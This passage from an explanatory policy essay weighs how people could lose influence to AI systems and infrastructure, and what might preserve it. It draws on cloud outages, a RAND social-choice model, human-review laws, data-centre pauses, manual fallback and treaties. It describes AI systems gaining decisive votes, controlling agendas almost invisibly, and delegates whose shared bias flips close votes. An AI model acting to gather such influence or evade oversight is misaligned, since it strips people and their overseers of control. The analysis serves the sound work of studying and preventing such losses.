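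Engineers identified the source within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. By then, the system that manages Amazon's servers had a huge backlog. It had to renew its connection with each server, but the renewals took so long that they timed out, and each failure added more work. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines. Later that morning, automatic health checks began removing healthy equipment from service, and engineers switched off the automatic removal too.

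The original fault lasted about two hours and 40 minutes, and its effects took almost 12 more hours to clear. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours and that Amazon's own video and music services also had problems. People who phoned companies that used Amazon's call-centre software heard busy tones, error messages or silence.

Microsoft's cloud failed for about eight hours on 29 October. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, failed on 18 November. *Cloudflare blames Bot Management system for yesterday's widespread outage* (CyberInsider, 2025) reports that this disrupted thousands of sites and services, including X. Cloudflare (2025) attributes the failure to a change in database permissions, which doubled the size of a file that helps tell people from automated visitors. The file then exceeded a fixed limit and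 crashed the software that directs traffic, according to ThousandEyes, which monitors networks. The problems started at 11:20 UTC. Most traffic had recovered by 14:30 and everything by 17:06, according to *Cloudflare Incident* (2025), an engineer's summary. Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December.

Ordinary software caused the AWS and Cloudflare failures, and people fixed both within a day. AWS switched off the faulty address automation worldwide until it could correct the defect, so its engineers could still do without it for a while. The outages are better evidence that people depend on this infrastructure than that they have lost control of it. But a repair that took experts most of a day would take longer if they could not understand the network without the systems that had failed.

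The outages also indicate how much harm a deliberate shutdown would do. Suppose a government wanted to close a cloud region because thousands of AI agents there were trading with one another in ways that harmed people. The same data centers would be running Signal, hospital records and payroll systems, so closing the region would also hurt the people officials were trying to protect. Officials might reasonably wait, but by the next year more people would depend on the region. Operators could reduce this problem by keeping computing for agents on separate machines, but they would lose some of the savings from sharing.

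### RAND's model of collective decisions

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the research organisation RAND, try to measure such losses before a crisis. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice whenever they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

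The following examples use committees that decide by simple majority.

| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Coalitions with only people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Three people | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Three people, two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Two people, three AI systems | 10 | 3 | 0 |

Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways in which people can lose influence. Automation can remove them from the group that decides, as when the committee shrinks from five people to three. An institution can also give AI systems a say, which Moon and Boudreaux call AI enfranchisement. The number and size of the coalitions are then the same as for five people, and only their membership changes. If the two AI systems in the third committee run on the same model and always vote alike, they need only one person's support to win, whereas the people must be unanimous to win without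 them.

AI systems can also control the agenda. A committee of five people might choose the site of a power station from a list of three, after an AI system has eliminated 197 others. Only the committee members vote, but they can't choose a site they have never heard of. An auditor who looked only at the final vote would find nothing wrong, so drawing up the list has to count as a decision too. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three mechanisms because it would be practically invisible.

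In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This is alarming if the coalition is small or contains no people, but it also describes a jury that must be unanimous, whose only minimal coalition is the whole jury.

Boudreaux gives several reasons people might be unable to recover from such a state. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. The committees illustrate the first reason, since three people can outvote and remove two AI systems, but two people need at least one AI system's vote to remove three. The other reasons are plausible, but the mathematics doesn't prove them. Real organisations are also subject to courts, owners and informal pressure, which a list of voters leaves out.

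### Measuring human influence

RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess how a new AI model affects human decision-making. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The trend matters more than any single figure, because each decision to hand more over to AI may be sensible by itself. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and other capital, to make it easier to notice production that no longer serves people.

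Reviewers may rarely override an AI system because it makes few mistakes or because they miss the mistakes it makes. Suppose two systems each make 10,000 recommendations and reviewers reject 30 from each. If the first system made 30 mistakes, the reviewers may have caught them all. If the second made 200, they missed at least 170. An auditor can distinguish between these cases by inserting known mistakes and counting how many the reviewers find. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

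Measurement costs little, so a country or company can start alone. The main weakness of measurement is that it doesn't change anything by itself. A company that found its reviewers approving everything might decide the reviewers were a waste of money.

### Reserving decisions for people

Some rules go further and require a human decision. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in many important decisions that would otherwise be fully automated. Since 2025, California has required a qualified clinician to make the decision when a health insurer rejects care as medically unnecessary. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) writes that human review is becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government, but doubts that it is enough to keep officials accountable.

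A person can satisfy such a rule by signing without much thought. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a program to reject over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 requests take 100 hours. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for about 150 doctors. If only one insurer spent that long, it would probably have to charge more than its rivals.

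Mitchell recommends "strategic friction", deliberately slowing a process at chosen points so that people pay attention. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as critical infrastructure and military decisions. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* adds that decisions made with AI need an identifiable person in authority and enough transparency for others to contest them. Applying these rules only to serious or irreversible decisions would reduce the burden, but someone would have to identify those decisions, and an AI system might end up doing it.

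### Pauses on data centres

Governments and local residents can stop infrastructure before it opens. Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022, when existing ones used about 7% of its electricity. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin, and in late 2025 the energy regulator ruled that new ones must provide generation or storage to match their demand if they want a connection. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents objected to a large project.

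Data Center Watch, a research project that follows local campaigns, counted $64 billion of data center projects in the United States that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. Most of these projects were only delayed and may still open.

Developers can also move. Many built in the Malaysian state of Johor while Singapore's pause was in force. In August 2025, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against bringing a large data-centre project inside the city limits, where it would have had access to city water. The developer changed the cooling system to use less water and continued with its plans outside the city.

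Texas has made one of the clearest attempts to reserve power for people. A 2025 law requires sites that draw at least 75 megawatts and connect after that year to be able to reduce their use or switch to backup power when the grid operator has to cut off customers. In an emergency, homes could keep electricity that would otherwise go to a data centre. But the law lets large new sites connect, and this requirement doesn't cover sites that connected earlier.

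These actions partly support Jedlička's case that societies resist, since elected officials acted while the industry was growing quickly and spending heavily. But most objections were about electricity bills, water, noise and land. A quiet data centre with its own power supply might face little opposition, even if all its customers were AI agents. Refusing permission to build a data centre is also much easier than closing one that hospitals and banks already use.

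Surveys suggest people would support some limits. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, nearly half of respondents wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps. They welcomed agents that saved them time, but didn't want to lose control in exchange. It's unclear how much convenience they would give up to keep control, which is what matters once a service is part of daily life.

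### Taxes and limits on automated firms

Taxes on automated firms could slow the replacement of workers and raise money for the people affected. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the revenue to support human participation in the economy as well as to pay people an income. South Korea came close to trying this in 2017, when it cut its tax break for investment in automation by up to two percentage points. The country still has more industrial robots per factory worker than any other, so the change was probably too small to have much effect.

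A country that acts alone may lose the industry it wants to tax. If a €1 billion factory earns 10% a year, a 30% tax on its profits takes €30 million a year. If moving to a country without the tax costs €100 million, the move would pay for itself in a little over three years. A copper mine can't move, so taxes on land and minerals would be easier to collect. Governments would also have to define an automated firm, and companies could avoid the definition by hiring a few people with little to do.

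Limits on what AI systems may own would address influence more directly. In 2024, Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI systems as legal persons, which prevents an AI from holding property in its own name there. However, an AI can still direct a company that a person formally owns. A more effective limit would have to cover control, perhaps by requiring human approval for large investments, and it would have the same problems as other human reviews.

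### Broad ownership of capital

Norway's state fund, which invests oil and gas revenue abroad, is the largest trial of broad ownership. It was worth over 20 trillion kroner in late 2025, or about 3.6 million kroner for each Norwegian. The government aims to spend around 3% of the fund a year, or about 107,000 kroner (roughly $10,000) per person. Most of this pays for public services.

Alaska's oil fund has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help reduce a budget deficit, and the state's highest court upheld the decision. How well a public fund protects people therefore depends on their government. Individual shares are harder to take away, but poor people may have to sell them in a bad year.

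A small country loses little by adopting this remedy alone. It can buy shares in other countries' automated industries, so that its people gain from growth it can't control or tax. But most countries don't have oil revenue like Norway's to pay for the shares. Forcing firms to hand over shares would be cheaper, but it could drive them away much as a tax would. Owning shares also doesn't give people the skills to run a power station, and if a fund lets an AI adviser decide how it votes, people get income without much influence.

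### Manual fallback and readable design

When hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, crews restored it within about six hours by driving to substations and closing the switches by hand. This fallback worked because the switches still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them. Operators at American nuclear power stations maintain such skills by spending roughly one week in six training in classrooms and simulators.

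At that rate, training takes about a sixth of the operators' working time. The cost would be small for a power station with a few dozen operators, but much larger for an automated industry that would otherwise employ nobody. If only one company kept a crew, it would have higher costs than its competitors in every year without an emergency. Regulators could remove this disadvantage within a country by requiring every company to keep a crew, as they do for nuclear power.

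People can't run some systems by hand, such as internet routing or a chip-making machine that needs thousands of corrections a second. The fallback for these systems would probably be older, simpler software that people understand, and enough spare capacity to run it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which would show whether such a fallback works.

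Standards for readable design would require systems to record their actions and reasons in a form that people can check. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that Google's engineers could read before they used it, so an AI-designed system can be understandable. But readable parts can still combine in confusing ways. Each copy of Amazon's address program followed simple rules, and the failure came from an unlikely coincidence in the timing of the copies. Readability may also rule out some of the most efficient designs, which again puts a company that insists on it at a disadvantage.

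### AI delegates

Citizens might keep up with automated institutions by using AI systems of their own. An AI delegate could read a 900-page planning application, object on a resident's behalf and ask the resident about anything important. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* suggests that such delegates could let people vote more often and on hundreds of measures. This would give them influence over questions they now leave to officials and lobbyists.

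The closest trials test whether AI can represent people's views accurately. Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed over 1,000 Americans for two hours each and built an AI agent from each interview. The agents reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own two weeks later. That is impressive, but survey answers have no consequences, and the experiment didn't test bargaining or unfamiliar questions.

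Shared errors are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose a million people vote through delegates on a new power line, and 510,000 of them support it. If 3% of delegates on each side vote the wrong way, 509,400 votes are still in favour. If a shared bias causes only the supporters' delegates to make this mistake, support falls to 494,700 and the measure fails. A company that supplied most of the delegates could therefore change close results without many people noticing.

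An individual can adopt a delegate without waiting for anyone else, though a cheap one may do badly against a large company's systems. People might also stop forming opinions for their delegates to represent, losing practice as doctors and pilots do. Public funding could give everyone a capable delegate, but citizens would then depend on the government for help opposing it.

### International agreement

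Several of these remedies are expensive mainly because a country or company has to adopt them alone. An agreement could impose the same costs on everyone. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits. Many put the rule into law, but in January 2026 the participating countries exempted US-based multinationals from its main provisions. A tax on automated industry would probably face similar pressure from whichever country had most of that industry.

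The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, dealt with outsiders more successfully. Members stopped trading in those chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, which gave those countries a reason to join, and eventually every country did. Members of a treaty on automation could similarly refuse to sell chips or machine tools to countries that ignored its rules. This is easier while a few suppliers remain essential, and it would have little effect on a country that had already built a closed production loop.

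In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not provide for inspections, and compliance would be difficult to check even with them. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't detect whether the people in a control room can overrule its software. Inspectors could ask a crew to run part of a grid manually for an hour, but a failed test could cause a blackout, so they would probably have to start with simulators or a few substations.
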